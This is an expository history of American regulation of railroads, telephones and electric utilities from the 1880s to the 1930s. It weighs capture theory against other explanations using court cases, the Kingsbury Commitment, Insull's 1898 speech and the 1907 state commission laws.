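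The courts did more than the commissioners to weaken the act. When the commission sued to enforce an order, judges let the railroad present new evidence. Railroads therefore held back their best arguments until a case reached court (Landry and Stone 2003, *The Trans-Missouri Case*). Judges often overturned orders the commission had issued without knowing all the facts. In 1892 the Supreme Court also allowed witnesses to refuse to answer the commission's questions unless the law gave them full immunity.

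Two decisions in 1897 removed most of the commission's remaining power. In May the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *ICC v. Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway* that Congress had not given the commission power to prescribe rates, whether maximum, minimum or exact. The commission could still find an existing rate unreasonable, but if it condemned a rate of $3 a ton, the railroad could charge $2.95 and the shipper would have to file a new complaint.

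In the *Alabama Midland* case, the court ruled that competition at one end of a route could make conditions there different enough to exempt a railroad from the short-haul rule. Such competition was the usual reason for low long-haul rates, so the exemption covered most of the cases that had led Congress to write the rule.

These victories freed the railroads from federal control of their rates, but the court also took away their substitute for pooling. In 1889 western railroads had formed the Trans-Missouri Freight Association, whose members agreed on rates without sharing traffic or revenue. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 applied to railroads and made the agreement illegal, which left them no lawful way to set rates together.

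The railroads kept asking Congress to legalize pooling. In a statement that the Railroad Gazette (1897) printed four days after the May decision, the commission opposed any pooling bill, including the one then before Congress, until Congress gave it real power over the railroads. A commission that served the railroads would have had no reason to insist on this. But Olney's 1892 advice still made sense for the railroads, because the weak commission gave the public an official place to complain while doing little to stop the practices people complained about.

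### A law the railroads wrote and two they did not

The Elkins Act of 1903 is Kolko's strongest example. James Logan of the Pennsylvania Railroad wrote the bill, according to Strub. A competing bill from a coalition of shippers would have let the commission set rates for two years at a time. Congress passed the railroads' version with hardly any opposition.

The act strengthened the ban on rebates. Under the 1887 law, the government had to show that a railroad had charged two customers different amounts for a similar service. After 1903, it only had to show that a single shipment had been charged less than the published rate (Fetter, *The Interstate Commerce Act Continued*). The act also removed imprisonment as a penalty and approved joint rates between connecting lines. It gave the commission no power to set rates, but the railroads again failed to get pooling legalized.

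There is strong evidence that railroads sought this law and shaped it. It is harder to show that the public lost by it, because small merchants also wanted to end the secret rebates given to their larger competitors. Harbeson accepts that railroads' earnings and average revenue per ton-mile rose once they stopped giving rebates, and that published prices make it easier for a few large firms to keep rates up. But Harbeson says nobody has shown that published rates rose significantly or that profits were unreasonable. The large customers who had been receiving rebates clearly paid more.

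The Hepburn Act of 1906 was a defeat for the railroads. By 1905 their income had risen for five years and their dividends had doubled. Of the 675 business groups that attended hearings that autumn, 484 wanted a stronger commission. Coal companies, many of which railroads owned or controlled, were the main opponents among the groups.

The Hepburn Act let the commission set maximum rates after a shipper complained. It also barred railroads from hauling goods they had produced, and extended regulation to pipelines and sleeping-car companies. Conservatives in the Senate secured court review of the commission's decisions.

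Some of the pressure came from inside the government. Burt reports that the commission campaigned for new powers from 1897 to 1906 and used the railroads' wish for legal pooling as a bargaining chip. Its chief statistician, Henry Carter Adams, drafted parts of the Hepburn Act. Most American economists who joined the debate also favored regulation, although Giocoli (2015) credits the best economic analysis to the minority who defended price discrimination as efficient. In December 1905 President Theodore Roosevelt dropped the proposal to legalize pooling. Burt objects that Kolko never explained why an industry supposedly in control received the penalties but not legal pooling.

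The pattern repeated in 1910, when President William Taft wanted to legalize pooling agreements. During the last days of debate, a group of railroads announced a joint rate increase. Congress struck out the pooling clause, and the resulting Mann-Elkins Act let the commission suspend any increase until the railroad had justified it. The act also deleted the words about similar circumstances from the short-haul rule, which made the rule enforceable again thirteen years after the Supreme Court had made it ineffective. These events are very hard to reconcile with Kolko's claim that railroads dominated federal regulation up to 1916.

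### Martin's argument that the commission starved the railroads

In *Enterprise Denied* (1971), Albro Martin took nearly the opposite view from Kolko, arguing that the laws from 1906 onward crippled the railroads by letting the commission hold down their rates while their costs were rising.

The railroad line from the first section earns its approved return of 6 percent, or $60,000 a year, by carrying 100,000 tons at $2 each. If wages and fuel add $20,000 to its costs and the commission refuses a rate increase, the return falls to 4 percent. The owners can earn more elsewhere, so they put off buying locomotives and laying second tracks. A 10 percent rate increase would have kept the return at 6 percent.

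Eastern railroads asked for that increase in 1910, as the Wilson Quarterly's *Killing the Railroads* recounts, and the commission refused it in 1911. They and other railroads made further requests in 1914, 1915 and 1917. Late in 1917 the federal government took over the railroads. Martin presents the takeover as the end of the story.

The refusals are strong evidence against capture in this period, since a commission that served the industry would have granted the money. The takeover is weaker evidence that regulation had ruined the railroads, because the country had gone to war that April and military traffic had clogged the lines. The economist George Hilton dismissed Martin's book in a review, arguing that any history of regulation should start from the theory of cartels, but a cartel theory has to explain why the commission kept the railroads short of money for a decade.

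### Minimum rates, certificates and legal pools in 1920

The *Transportation Act of 1920* returned the railroads from federal control to their owners and gave the industry much of what it had sought since the 1880s. Railroads could pool traffic if the commission approved. The commission could set minimum rates as well as maximum ones, and it had to aim for a fair return on the value of the industry's property. No railroad could build a new line without a certificate of convenience and necessity.

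A minimum rate stops two competing railroads from undercutting each other, which their own agreements could not do. In the valley example, a floor of $2 a ton would have stopped them from driving the rate towards $1. Shippers would have lost the low prices of the rate war, and the line that wanted to cut its rate to win customers would have lost its best way to compete.

Certificates gave established railroads a formal opportunity to oppose newcomers. In 1928 the Lisbon Railroad applied to build a line from the Ohio River to Youngstown. Steelmakers there had tried for ten years, without success, to persuade existing railroads to offer them a route by river and rail. Youngstown businesses supported the application, but the Pennsylvania, the Baltimore and Ohio, and the Pittsburgh and Lake Erie railroads intervened to oppose it.

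But the act also put new burdens on railroads. They now needed permission to close unprofitable lines and to issue shares or bonds. The government could take part of the strongest companies' profits to help the weakest, and the commission had to draw up a plan to merge all railroads into a limited number of systems. Long-term contract theory predicts this combination, in which investors accept controls in return for a more secure income. The protection against new railroads was also worth less than it would have been in 1880, because the country already had most of the track it needed and the new competition was coming by road.

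### Trucks and the best date for entrenchment

The Motor Carrier Act of August 1935 extended the commission's control to trucks and buses. A new firm that wanted to carry goods for the public between states now had to show that the service was necessary, while firms already operating on June 1 of that year could claim their routes without this proof. The commission could also set minimum rates for trucks, so a trucker could not always win freight from a railroad by charging less.

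Railroads had a strong interest in both rules. Stigler's evidence on truck weights shows that they were already using state law against truckers, and Huntington says that their political support helped the commission extend its authority over other forms of transport. But in *United States v. Rock Island Motor Transit Co* (1951), the Supreme Court let the commission restrict a railroad's trucking subsidiary to service that supplemented its trains. Established trucking firms also gained protection from newcomers, perhaps more than the railroads did.

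If entrenchment means that the law itself shields established firms from competitors, the 1935 law fits best. The 1920 rules were friendlier to railroads than any before them, but they protected an industry that few newcomers wanted to enter, and they limited its profits. In 1935 trucks were real competitors, and the natural monopoly argument gives almost no reason to keep new firms out of trucking or bus service.

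## Telephones: the Bell System's bargain with government, 1907 to 1934

AT&T, the parent company of the Bell System, publicly asked for legal protection from newcomers well before the railroads, which had fought over rates for decades, gained it in 1920 and 1935. From 1907 AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, argued that telephone service should be a monopoly and that public commissions should control its prices. By 1934 the United States had roughly that arrangement. Historians disagree about how much of it Vail won from government and how much telephone users wanted anyway.

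### The market before regulation

According to Gabel (1969), in *The Early Competitive Era in Telephone Communication, 1893-1920*, Bell's return on investment averaged nearly 46 percent while it held the basic patents, but the number of telephones grew by only about 6 percent a year. Once the patents expired, Bell had to compete with the independents, the telephone companies outside its system, and its growth rate more than tripled. Its average yearly revenue per telephone fell from $88 in 1895 to $43 in 1907, and by then its return was about 8 percent.

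In 1907 the independents had about half of the country's telephones, but according to Mueller, more than half of these were in places that Bell did not serve. In 1902 two or more companies served 451 of the 1,002 cities that had telephone service and more than 4,000 people, and these companies usually refused to link their networks.

Businesses paid most for this duplication. In Louisville, Kentucky, about 31 percent of business subscribers rented telephones from both companies in 1910, against about 10 percent of households. The independents answered that subscribing to both systems let a business reach many more telephones. In Indianapolis, a business paid $72 a year in 1898 to reach 2,286 other telephones. After a rival company entered, a business could subscribe to both systems for $94 and reach 21,000.

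Vail denied that competition had brought rates down, pointing out that Bell's rates had also fallen in towns where it had no rival. In 1909 it charged businesses an average of $36.00 a year in those towns and $41.25 where it had competition. The comparison proves little, because a company that fears a rival may cut its price before one arrives. Gabel adds that Bell had made no comparable savings while its patents kept competitors out.

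### What Vail proposed

In 1907 a banking group led by J. P. Morgan and George Baker took control of AT&T and made Vail president. His slogan was "One System, One Policy, Universal Service." AT&T explained it in annual reports, which it sent to thousands of newspapers as well as to shareholders.

Vail argued that nobody can predict whom they will need to call, so a partial network will fail its customers at unpredictable moments. He also thought that only central control could keep equipment and operating methods compatible across the country. Two exchanges with different subscribers do not sell the same service, so customers cannot choose between them on price alone. Vail concluded that each place should have a single telephone company, and that a commission, rather than competition, should restrain its rates.

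"Universal service" therefore meant that every subscriber could call every other. Mueller shows that it did not mean a telephone in every home, or subsidies for people who could not afford one. That meaning became common only in the 1970s.

Vail opposed linking Bell's lines to its rivals', arguing that small companies would then live off Bell's investment and that mismatched equipment would spoil the service. The equipment objection is weak, because from October 1907 Bell connected with independents that used other manufacturers' telephones, as long as they did not compete with it.

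In the 1907 report Vail accepted public control provided it was "independent, intelligent, considerate, thorough and just" and allowed capital a fair return. By 1910 he was arguing that, in exchange, a company under state control deserved state protection from rivals that served only the profitable customers. He wrote that competition and regulation were "inconsistent with each other," in a passage that Mises Wire quotes. He also insisted that commissions should not manage the companies they regulated. The request for entry limits fits Stigler's theory of regulation, but Vail's offer of controlled rates and service to the whole community in return also fits the view of regulation as a long-term contract.

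His private reasons were more defensive. *The Competitive Years*, a history of this period, quotes a 1906 letter, which it attributes to Vail, reporting the advice of a former city official on the company's payroll. The official expected some public authority to take control of telephones eventually, and thought a company that came forward first might get terms "much less onerous" than one that resisted. Gabel suggests that the bankers also liked how the Interstate Commerce Commission had calmed railroad rate wars, but quotes none of them.

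AT&T wanted states rather than cities to regulate it. New York and Chicago supplied 30 to 35 percent of Bell's earnings, according to *The Competitive Years*, so a rate cut in either city would have hurt the whole system. City councils could also be hostile. The Los Angeles council set rates so low that both local companies lost money.

### Isolating the remaining rivals

Without waiting for legislators, Vail offered easier terms for connecting to Bell's long-distance lines to independents that did not compete with Bell. These companies controlled access to thousands of small towns. The share of their telephones connected to Bell rose from 25 percent at the start of 1907 to 89 percent at the start of 1914. Each company that joined gave Bell's subscribers more people to call and left the competing independents with fewer connections that Bell lacked.

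In 1909 AT&T also cut its long-distance rates in selected Ohio cities, targeting the United States Telephone Company, one of the strongest independent systems. Bell's traffic in those cities rose by 53 percent while its revenue fell by only 12 percent. United States Telephone's owners decided to sell, and the business ended up with J. P. Morgan & Co., whose founder's group controlled AT&T.

Antitrust law made the company's position worse. The company had signed 99-year contracts that barred local exchanges from using any other long-distance carrier, and it sued when sixteen of the exchanges also connected to Bell. In 1909 the court ruled that the contracts created a monopoly. Local exchanges could then choose their carriers, but the company lost its main advantage over Bell, which was much larger.

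Vail then offered to buy or trade. At a Chicago hotel in 1910, accompanied by a partner from Morgan's bank, he proposed that AT&T take most of the large cities and long-distance lines and leave the smaller places to the independents. Bell faced a rival in 59 percent of the larger towns where it operated in 1907, and in 37 percent by October 1913.

### State commissions and forced connection

Between 1909 and 1913, 28 states gave commissions power over telephone companies. The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 gave the Interstate Commerce Commission authority over interstate telephone service. Gabel found no mention of telephones in the House committee's hearings on the bill, and members added them to it on the floor. The independents' national association supported the change and asked for protection from Bell's practice of selling below cost. The commission handled only four telephone rate cases in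 the next 24 years, none of them important, so the states did most of the regulating.

From 1907 to 1913, 26 states also passed laws that let a commission order two telephone companies to connect. Local users normally had to petition for the order, and the commission had to find that the connection would serve the public. Hotels, merchants and city governments wanted these laws. So did some independents, who hoped to use Bell's long-distance lines, and in 1911 their national association endorsed compulsory connection.

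Bell opposed the laws, and so did the independents most committed to competing with it, led by Burt Hubbell of Buffalo. These independents thought that linked companies would soon stop competing. Bell's managers feared that linking the networks would help rivals survive, so they refused when B. E. Sunny, who ran Bell's Chicago company, proposed voluntary connections in 1910.

Two Wisconsin towns provide a test of these predictions. In La Crosse, Bell had 1,400 subscribers and the local independent had 4,200. Some residents took Bell's service only for its long-distance lines. The state commission ordered Bell to open those lines to the independent's subscribers, with a surcharge to compensate Bell. The independent's subscribers could then call distant cities and reach three times as many local subscribers as Bell's customers could. Bell lost customers over the next four years until its exchange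 closed. In Janesville, the commission linked the local exchanges as well, so neither company could offer a wider reach. Their market shares stabilized, although the two later merged. Connecting only the long-distance lines seems to have helped the larger local company, an advantage that connecting the local exchanges removed, but two small towns are weak evidence.

Commissions almost never forced competing exchanges in large cities to connect. Some blocked new competitors instead. In 1912 Ohio's commission refused to let a company build a system in the village of New Washington, although the company promised lower rates and had the village government's support.

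Bell often had the commissioners' sympathy, but it could not get the laws it needed to finish buying its rivals. Bills to prevent competition or allow mergers between rivals failed in Wisconsin, Illinois and Ohio in 1909 and 1910, and Nebraska's governor vetoed one in 1911.

### The Kingsbury letter

By 1913 AT&T was in trouble with the federal government. A federal attorney in Portland, Oregon, had sued it in 1912 for trying to monopolize telephone service in the Pacific Northwest. Postmaster General Albert Burleson wanted the government to own the long-distance lines. When AT&T tried to buy the Morgan-owned companies in Ohio, officials made clear they would treat the purchase as a violation of the Sherman Antitrust Act. On December 19, 1913, Nathan Kingsbury, a vice president, wrote to Attorney General James McReynolds and made three promises.

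AT&T agreed to sell its controlling stake in Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, and did. The financier George Perkins, a former Morgan partner, objected in *Interview with George Perkins, December 1913* that the companies' alliance had given the public cheap overnight telegrams and let people send telegrams by telephone. Pai argues that AT&T gave up little in the sale, because Western Union's network was not built to compete for long-distance calls.

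AT&T also promised to stop buying telephone companies that competed with it. This was the most important concession, since Bell still faced an independent rival in 1,234 towns and cities. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* and Public Knowledge's *100th Anniversary of the Kingsbury Commitment* (2013) report that the promise applied only where the Interstate Commerce Commission objected. Mueller and Gabel, who cite the letter as AT&T printed it, mention no such condition. Gabel notes that Bell remained free to buy companies that did not compete with it.

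Finally, AT&T offered to connect independent exchanges to its long-distance lines, but on terms that made the offer nearly worthless:

- The two exchanges had to be more than fifty miles apart, and about 95 percent of all calls covered less than that.
- The independent had to build its own line to the nearest Bell exchange.
- Its customers paid Bell's normal rate plus ten cents a call, two or three times the surcharge that state commissions usually set.
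- Bell's operators had to handle the whole long-distance circuit, on Bell's lines wherever it had them.
- Independent subscribers could call Bell subscribers, but Bell subscribers could not call them.

Mueller found no sizable independent that used the offer. The number of independent telephones connected to Bell grew by 8 percent from 1912 to 1913, but by only 4 percent from 1914 to 1915 and 3 percent from 1915 to 1916.

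The letter did not require rival exchanges in the same city to connect, so a Louisville merchant still needed two telephones. It shut rival long-distance companies out of calls from independent exchanges to Bell's, even where they had a suitable line. It also did not cover equipment making. Western Electric, Bell's manufacturing arm, had begun selling to independents in Vail's first years, but Bell's operating companies still did not buy from independent manufacturers.

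The independents nevertheless called the settlement a "gift from Santa Claus Bell," though they dismissed its long-distance terms as "absurd." They expected to negotiate better ones but failed. Wilson (1913), in *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, found it "very gratifying" that the company had volunteered to adjust to competition. Perkins disliked settling the matter this way because a private understanding between a company and an attorney general depended on the "personal views of succeeding administrations," an objection that proved shrewd.

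### How the ban on purchases came apart

In 1914 the attorney general's office began allowing some mergers between competing local exchanges, according to History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted*. From 1917, Bell could buy a competing company if it sold the same number of telephones to independents elsewhere.

| Year | Telephones Bell bought | Telephones Bell sold | Rule or event |
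|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 135,924 | 42,645 | Antitrust suit filed in July |
| 1913 | 19,187 | 16,617 | Settlement in December |
| 1914 | 23,327 | 1,729 | Ban on buying competitors, with the first exceptions |
| 1917 | 131,853 | 10,333 | Purchases allowed if Bell sold as many telephones |
| 1918 | 104,497 | 111,757 | Government takeover in August |
| 1921 | 157,337 | 43,960 | Willis-Graham Act |
| 1922 | 26,341 | 7,747 | AT&T promises restraint |
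| 1923 | 124,611 | 3,386 | Same promise in force |

Bell's purchases of independent telephone companies collapsed in 1913, before Kingsbury wrote the letter. The antitrust case is the most likely reason, and the settlement kept purchases low for three more years.

Trading telephones suited both Bell and the independents. In western New York, Bell took over Buffalo, and the independents took over Rochester and Jamestown. The telephone totals stayed balanced, but customers in all three cities lost their choice of company.

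Customers often supported these deals, for varying reasons. In Los Angeles, two companies each had about half the market. A city engineer reported in 1914 that linking their networks would cost $400,000 to build and at least $500,000 a year to run, about a third of their combined revenue, and recommended a merger instead. Voters still backed compulsory connection the next year, by 63,194 to 14,921. When Bell's franchise expired in 1916, the city refused to renew it without a merger, and a Bell-owned company took over all service in May 1917. In Kentucky, 63 percent of voters approved a constitutional amendment that exempted telephone companies from a ban on mergers.

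Mueller concludes that, under Buffalo's new rates, the savings went mainly to medium-sized businesses that had been paying both telephone companies. The Postal Telegraph company, a heavy user, protested that its telephone bill would triple. Households on the cheapest shared lines kept their monthly rate but had to pay extra after 600 calls a year.

In August 1918 the federal government took over the telephone system as a war measure. Burleson's Post Office ran it for a year, during which officials encouraged mergers. The government then returned AT&T's property, and the country never came as close to public ownership again.

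By then competing exchanges remained in about 1,000 places. Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act in 1921, which let the Interstate Commerce Commission approve mergers between competing telephone companies and ended the 1913 ban. Bell wanted the law, and so did many independents, which could not raise money to rebuild and could not legally sell to Bell, the only likely buyer. A House member reported that some of them were close to bankruptcy. The Senate sponsor acknowledged that customers might pay more, but argued that one system was better than two "even though it may be at an advanced rate."

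The commission approved 271 of the 274 acquisitions that came before it up to 1934. This approval rate may overstate its leniency, because buyers and sellers had usually agreed before they applied, and companies could drop proposals they expected to fail. After Bell's burst of buying in 1921 alarmed the independents, AT&T promised in June 1922 to buy them only when public convenience or special reasons required it. Gabel says the exceptions let Bell buy whatever it wanted, and its purchases in 1923 support this.

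Broadband Breakfast reports that Bell's share of American telephones rose from 64 percent in 1921 to 83 percent in 1939. Between 1921 and 1934 Bell bought about 970,000 more telephones than it sold, roughly 7 percent of the nearly 14 million in the country in 1921. These purchases directly account for well under half of the rise. Most of it came from growth, including in territories where Bell no longer had a competitor.

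The Communications Act of 1934 moved interstate telephone regulation to a new Federal Communications Commission. It required companies to charge just and reasonable rates, publish them, and get federal permission for new interstate lines. The commission could order carriers to connect their lines, and it inherited the power to approve telephone mergers. The states kept control of local rates. The act also directed the commission to study dealings between Bell's operating companies and affiliates such as Western Electric, because state regulators had struggled to get that information. AT&T lobbied hard against stricter provisions on rates and competition, which were not enacted. By 1934 it was defending a monopoly it already had, so the events of 1907 to 1921 are better evidence of how the monopoly came about.

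### The historians' explanations

Pai calls the settlement "a wolf in sheep's clothing" and a case of regulatory capture. In Pai's view, AT&T gave up things it did not need, escaped a breakup and won the government's approval for dividing the country into territories. Gabel also blames policy, arguing that competition from 1893 to 1920 brought benefits well above its costs and that a "Bell-inspired, protectionist" approach to regulation failed to preserve it. Gabel relies heavily on the Federal Communications Commission's 1930s investigation of AT&T, whose findings were hostile to the company.

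These accounts are most convincing about AT&T's intentions. Vail asked in print for protection from competitors, and the long-distance terms of 1913 appear designed to protect AT&T's network. The accounts are less convincing about the ban on purchases, which AT&T accepted under threat of prosecution. The ban stopped deals the company wanted, and AT&T needed help from the Justice Department and later Congress to escape it.

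Public Knowledge, a consumer group, credits the settlement with establishing that telephone networks should connect to one another. The principle may have mattered later, but Mueller's figures show almost no effect on connections at the time. A better argument that the letter was a real check is that it kept large independents in business while they waited for the rules to change. Those companies then had territories to trade, and some survived for decades. Gabel counts 17 million telephones outside the Bell System in 1968. But most of the independents had no local competitor, so the check protected companies more than their customers' choices.

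Mueller argues that customers ended competition because they wanted one connected network. Subscribers in Buffalo were moving to Bell, which had nearly three times as many telephones as its rival, while those in Jamestown were moving to the independent, the larger company there. Hubbell described this trend in a letter asking for permission to merge, so he had a reason to make competition look doomed, but he had also been one of the firmest defenders of competition. The votes in Los Angeles and Kentucky also support Mueller's explanation.

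But customers could want one network without wanting one company. Los Angeles voters chose connection by four to one, but the result was a merger. Mueller's own evidence shows that Bell withheld connection to get mergers and higher rates. In 1912 a Bell executive in Kentucky expected both companies to keep operating "until the people there get tired of two systems." Customers did get impatient, partly because Bell refused to connect.

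Other historians put more weight on Bell's tactics and on local politics. David Weiman and Richard Levin's 1994 study of Southern Bell describes a campaign in which the company priced below cost, built long-distance lines ahead of demand, refused to connect competitors, and pressured local regulators. These tactics may help explain why competition was much weaker in the South, but this explanation does not fit cities such as Los Angeles, where a large independent was still healthy when it merged.

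Richard John argues in *Network Nation* (2010) that managers in places such as Chicago brought in small users partly because they feared that city councils would otherwise punish the company, so rival companies deserve less credit for cheap service. Robert MacDougall's *The People's Network* (2014) compares the American Midwest with central Canada. Midwestern cities could use their control of the streets to admit independents, while Bell's Canadian company had a federal charter that protected it from city governments. If MacDougall is right, Vail's preference for state commissions mattered more than the Kingsbury letter, because state commissions took decisions away from the city governments that had let competitors in.

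### Without the settlement

The surviving letters and reports are good evidence of what AT&T wanted, but not of what would have happened if McReynolds had refused the offer. The government might have won its suit and broken up the company, as it had broken up Standard Oil in 1911. Or it might have lost, leaving Bell free to buy its rivals in 1914 rather than 1921. Congress might also have nationalized the long-distance lines, as Burleson wanted, a step the settlement made less urgent.

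The records also do not show whether a national rule requiring local companies to connect would have preserved competition. The only trials were in places with a few thousand subscribers, and switching calls between two large systems was costly with the equipment of the time. The Los Angeles estimate of a third of revenue comes from a single engineer's report, though contemporaries regarded it as impartial.

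Competition might have ended in many cities without federal intervention. If Buffalo was typical, subscribers were already concentrating in the larger exchange in each city, and the settlement affected who owned the surviving monopoly more than whether one emerged. But the two Los Angeles companies were still almost equal in size in 1916, more than twenty years after Bell's patents expired, and Mueller thinks both could have survived indefinitely if the city had let them charge enough to cover their costs.

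## Electricity: Samuel Insull, the reformers and the state commissions

Nine years before Theodore Vail offered to accept public control of telephones, Samuel Insull made a similar offer for electricity. Insull had started as Thomas Edison's private secretary and by 1898 ran Chicago Edison. Most other electric executives thought public control too radical, but by 1907 their trade association supported it, and New York and Wisconsin had passed laws giving state commissions power over electric companies. Reformers who distrusted the companies wanted those laws too, so historians disagree about which side shaped them.

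### The trouble with city councils

A city council could grant electric franchises to several rivals. Downey (1912), in *Regulation of Urban Utilities in Iowa*, reports that many people obtained a franchise only to make an established company buy them out. McGuire and Granovetter (1999), in *Using Public Policy-Making to Lock-In an Industry Structure*, report that some established companies bribed city officials and others persuaded General Electric not to sell equipment to cities that wanted their own plants.

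Real competition could also end badly. The gas and electric companies of La Crosse, Wisconsin, merged in 1901, and local businessmen who feared a monopoly started a rival company. It cut prices, lost money and leased its plant to the merged company within about a year. A second group then spent $350,000 on another plant and sold out as well. Downey found that the surviving monopoly carried claims of $1,732,000 on property that would cost $700,000 to rebuild. A 6 percent return on the claims would cost customers about $104,000 a year, compared with $42,000 for the same return on the property.

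Short franchises made borrowing expensive. If a company wanted to sell a twenty-year bond when its franchise had five years left, lenders had to consider that the council might not renew the franchise.

Milwaukee's dominant utility ran both the streetcars and the electric lights, and its head, Henry Clay Payne, was powerful in the state Republican party. Ranney's *Taming the jungle of public utilities* describes how Payne raised fares in 1894, during a depression. The city council responded by raising the company's taxes, but Payne got a court to overturn the increase and then persuaded the legislature to cut the company's taxes. In 1900 the council extended the company's franchise by thirty years despite protests across the city. Robert La Follette made the public's anger at utilities part of his campaign for governor.

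Many cities considered owning their electric plants instead, and from 1895 on, more than 230 created one. McGuire and Granovetter say nearly every study of the period found that municipal plants charged less than private companies for equal or better service. But most were small. In 1907 they made up 27 percent of the country's generating plants but had only 8 percent of sales. Downey counted only four cities of more than 30,000 people that ran their own electric plants in 1899, and blamed political appointments and padded payrolls for the failure of most large municipal ventures.

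### Insull's argument

Insull spoke to the National Electric Light Association, the industry's trade body, in Chicago on June 7, 1898. *The Insull Speech of 1898* (Bradley, 2010) reprints the part on public control, which begins with municipal ownership. Insull said municipal ownership would replace industrial management with political management.

He then turned to interest, which he said was the largest part of an electric company's costs because the company invests a great deal and sells comparatively little each year. Competition raises interest costs, he argued, because rivals build duplicate plants and frightened investors demand higher rates. The rivals eventually merge, and customers go on paying for both plants. Insull concluded that one company should have exclusive control of each territory and that, in return, public bodies should fix its charges at "cost plus a reasonable profit."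 He said that safer investments would mean lower interest and therefore lower prices.

Suppose a company invests $1 million, spends $100,000 a year on coal and wages, and sells 2 million kilowatt-hours a year. If investors want 8 percent, it must charge 9 cents a kilowatt-hour. If they accept 5 percent because the company has a secure franchise, the price can fall to 7.5 cents. If a second company builds an identical plant to share the same customers, both companies pay 8 percent, and total spending on coal and wages stays the same, the price has to average 13 cents. Avoiding the second plant therefore saves 4 cents a kilowatt-hour, and safer investment saves another 1.5 cents.

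Insull supported the argument by referring generally to large American cities and Europe, but gave no figures. His company's record supports it only in part. McGuire and Granovetter report that Chicago Edison's rate fell from 20 cents in 1892 to 10 cents in 1897, when Insull had no legal guarantee against rivals. Giberson, in *Samuel Insull's Argument for State Regulation of Monopoly Electric Utilities*, notes that Insull cut prices throughout his career, both as a competitor and as a monopolist.

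Giberson also objects that Insull defended private managers who would face no competition by praising the efficiency of private managers in competitive markets. Insull had told his audience that economical management required self-interest and the need to earn a return. But a company that can charge customers for its costs, plus a profit, has less reason to keep those costs down. Public officials would have to replace the pressure from rivals, and Insull did not explain how they would know what electricity ought to cost.

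Insull was also vague about which officials should have control. He spoke of franchises "conserving municipal control" and of control "by commission or otherwise." Bradley, like McGuire and Granovetter, says Insull already preferred state to city control, but the passage Bradley reprints is much clearer about exclusive territory and cost-based prices than about a state commission.

### Why the industry came round

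Insull's speech led the association to set up a committee to press for state commissions, but most members opposed it. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Our Industry's Declaration of Independence* says their growing fear of city takeovers changed their minds. The association formed a committee on municipal ownership in 1904 and one on public policy in 1906, and in 1907 the public policy committee set out principles for state commissions. The magazine also cites the financial panic of 1907, which made borrowing harder. The panic cannot explain the first laws, because it began in October, after New York and Wisconsin had passed theirs.

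Executives could study the example of Massachusetts. The state had created a gas board in 1885, under a law that Bradley says the Boston Gas Company largely drafted, and later gave the board power over electricity. By 1904 Insull's allies knew that regulation there had made it easier for companies to raise money and harder for cities to take them over. They also knew that Massachusetts barred factories and apartment buildings that made their own power from selling the surplus across a street. Such private plants supplied more than half of the country's electricity. According to figures from a Boston Edison executive's staff, every large regulated company paid dividends, but only a third of the small ones did.

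The large electric companies therefore had two reasons to support regulation besides fear of public ownership. They expected it to make capital cheaper for them, and it could hold back private producers.

### The National Civic Federation's inquiry

The companies had failed to get regulation on their own. In 1893 one of Insull's associates organized 150 Pennsylvania companies to ask for it, without success, and New Jersey's early commission collapsed in scandal. The companies found a more respectable platform in the National Civic Federation, founded in 1900, which brought executives together with public officials, academics and moderate union leaders. In 1905 it began a large study of public and private ownership of utilities in the United States and Britain. Its secretary, Ralph Easley, publicly promised the whole truth but privately called the study "preventive of socialism."

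McGuire and Granovetter read the federation's correspondence and found no good evidence that Insull or other executives started the inquiry, but they found that the industry heavily influenced it once it began. Insull suggested which utility executives should sit on its committees, and the federation appointed them. Utilities, their executives and their suppliers paid nearly all of the $150,000 cost. Easley told the chief fundraiser, a General Electric official, to assure donors that they were "furnishing the material to combat municipal ownership."

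The organizers left out officials of big-city lighting plants, farmers and westerners, who knew public ownership best. Municipal plants gave investigators detailed accounts, while private companies refused to let them examine their books or value their property. The experts also added property taxes and franchise fees to the costs of city plants, which can be a fair way to compare the two, but they did not subtract the payments some plants already made in place of taxes.

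Even so, the 21 investigators only partly shared the industry's view. All agreed that competition had failed, and 19 thought utilities, whether public or private, worked best as regulated monopolies. But 20 also wanted cities to have the power and the credit to buy out private companies. Charles Edgar, a Boston Edison executive close to Insull, and the General Electric official got regulation discussed by accepting that municipal plants were legitimate and that private ones had problems. The two sides then wrote separate conclusions. Frank Parsons, an advocate of public ownership, found municipal plants economical, while Edgar called them inefficient and "socialistic."

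The federation presented the study as a recommendation for state regulation, although the investigators had avoided choosing between state and city control. It held dinners for leading citizens in several cities, and utilities paid to send advance copies to officials and newspapers. Early press reviewers called the study inconclusive.

The finished report cannot have persuaded the legislatures of New York or Wisconsin, although ideas and people from the inquiry reached both states earlier. Letters that McGuire and Granovetter cite show the committee still bargaining over the text in June 1907 and later. New York's governor approved that state's law on June 6, and Wisconsin enacted its own on July 9. The report's influence is easier to see in the states that acted later. Thirteen states had adopted laws on this pattern by 1911, and 17 more did so in the two years after the federation produced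 a model bill.

### The New York and Wisconsin laws

Wisconsin's utility law built on an existing agency, the railroad commission that La Follette had won in 1905. *The Public Service Commission Law of Wisconsin* traces the law's background to disputes over railroad taxes before 1903. In 1906, progressive legislators asked John R. Commons, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, to draft a wider law. Commons was also secretary of the federation's inquiry and later wrote that the bill included nearly all of the inquiry's recommendations.

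New York's new governor, Charles Evans Hughes, backed the state's law. He had become famous in 1905 as counsel to a legislative inquiry into New York City's gas and electric companies. Hughes toured the state to build support, and federation officials promoted the idea to business groups. The State of New York's *Public Service Commissions Law* (1907) created two five-member commissions, one for New York City and one for the rest of the state. No commissioner could own utility stocks or bonds. The city did not accept the law, but the legislature passed it anyway and made the city pay most of its commission's expenses. If the city refused, a court would set the amount.

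In *Regulation of Public Utilities*, Allen Foote (1911) compares the Wisconsin and New York bills in a paper written before either passed. He favored Wisconsin's and called New York's "a club." Both legislatures amended their bills before passing them, but the comparison shows what the drafters wanted.

| | New York's bill | Wisconsin's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Commissions could prescribe uniform accounts and required sworn annual reports | Commission had to prescribe uniform accounts, and companies could keep no others |
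| Valuation | No provision | Commission had to value every utility's property and publish the result |
| Stocks and bonds | Companies needed permission to issue them | No control, because other bills then pending dealt with it |
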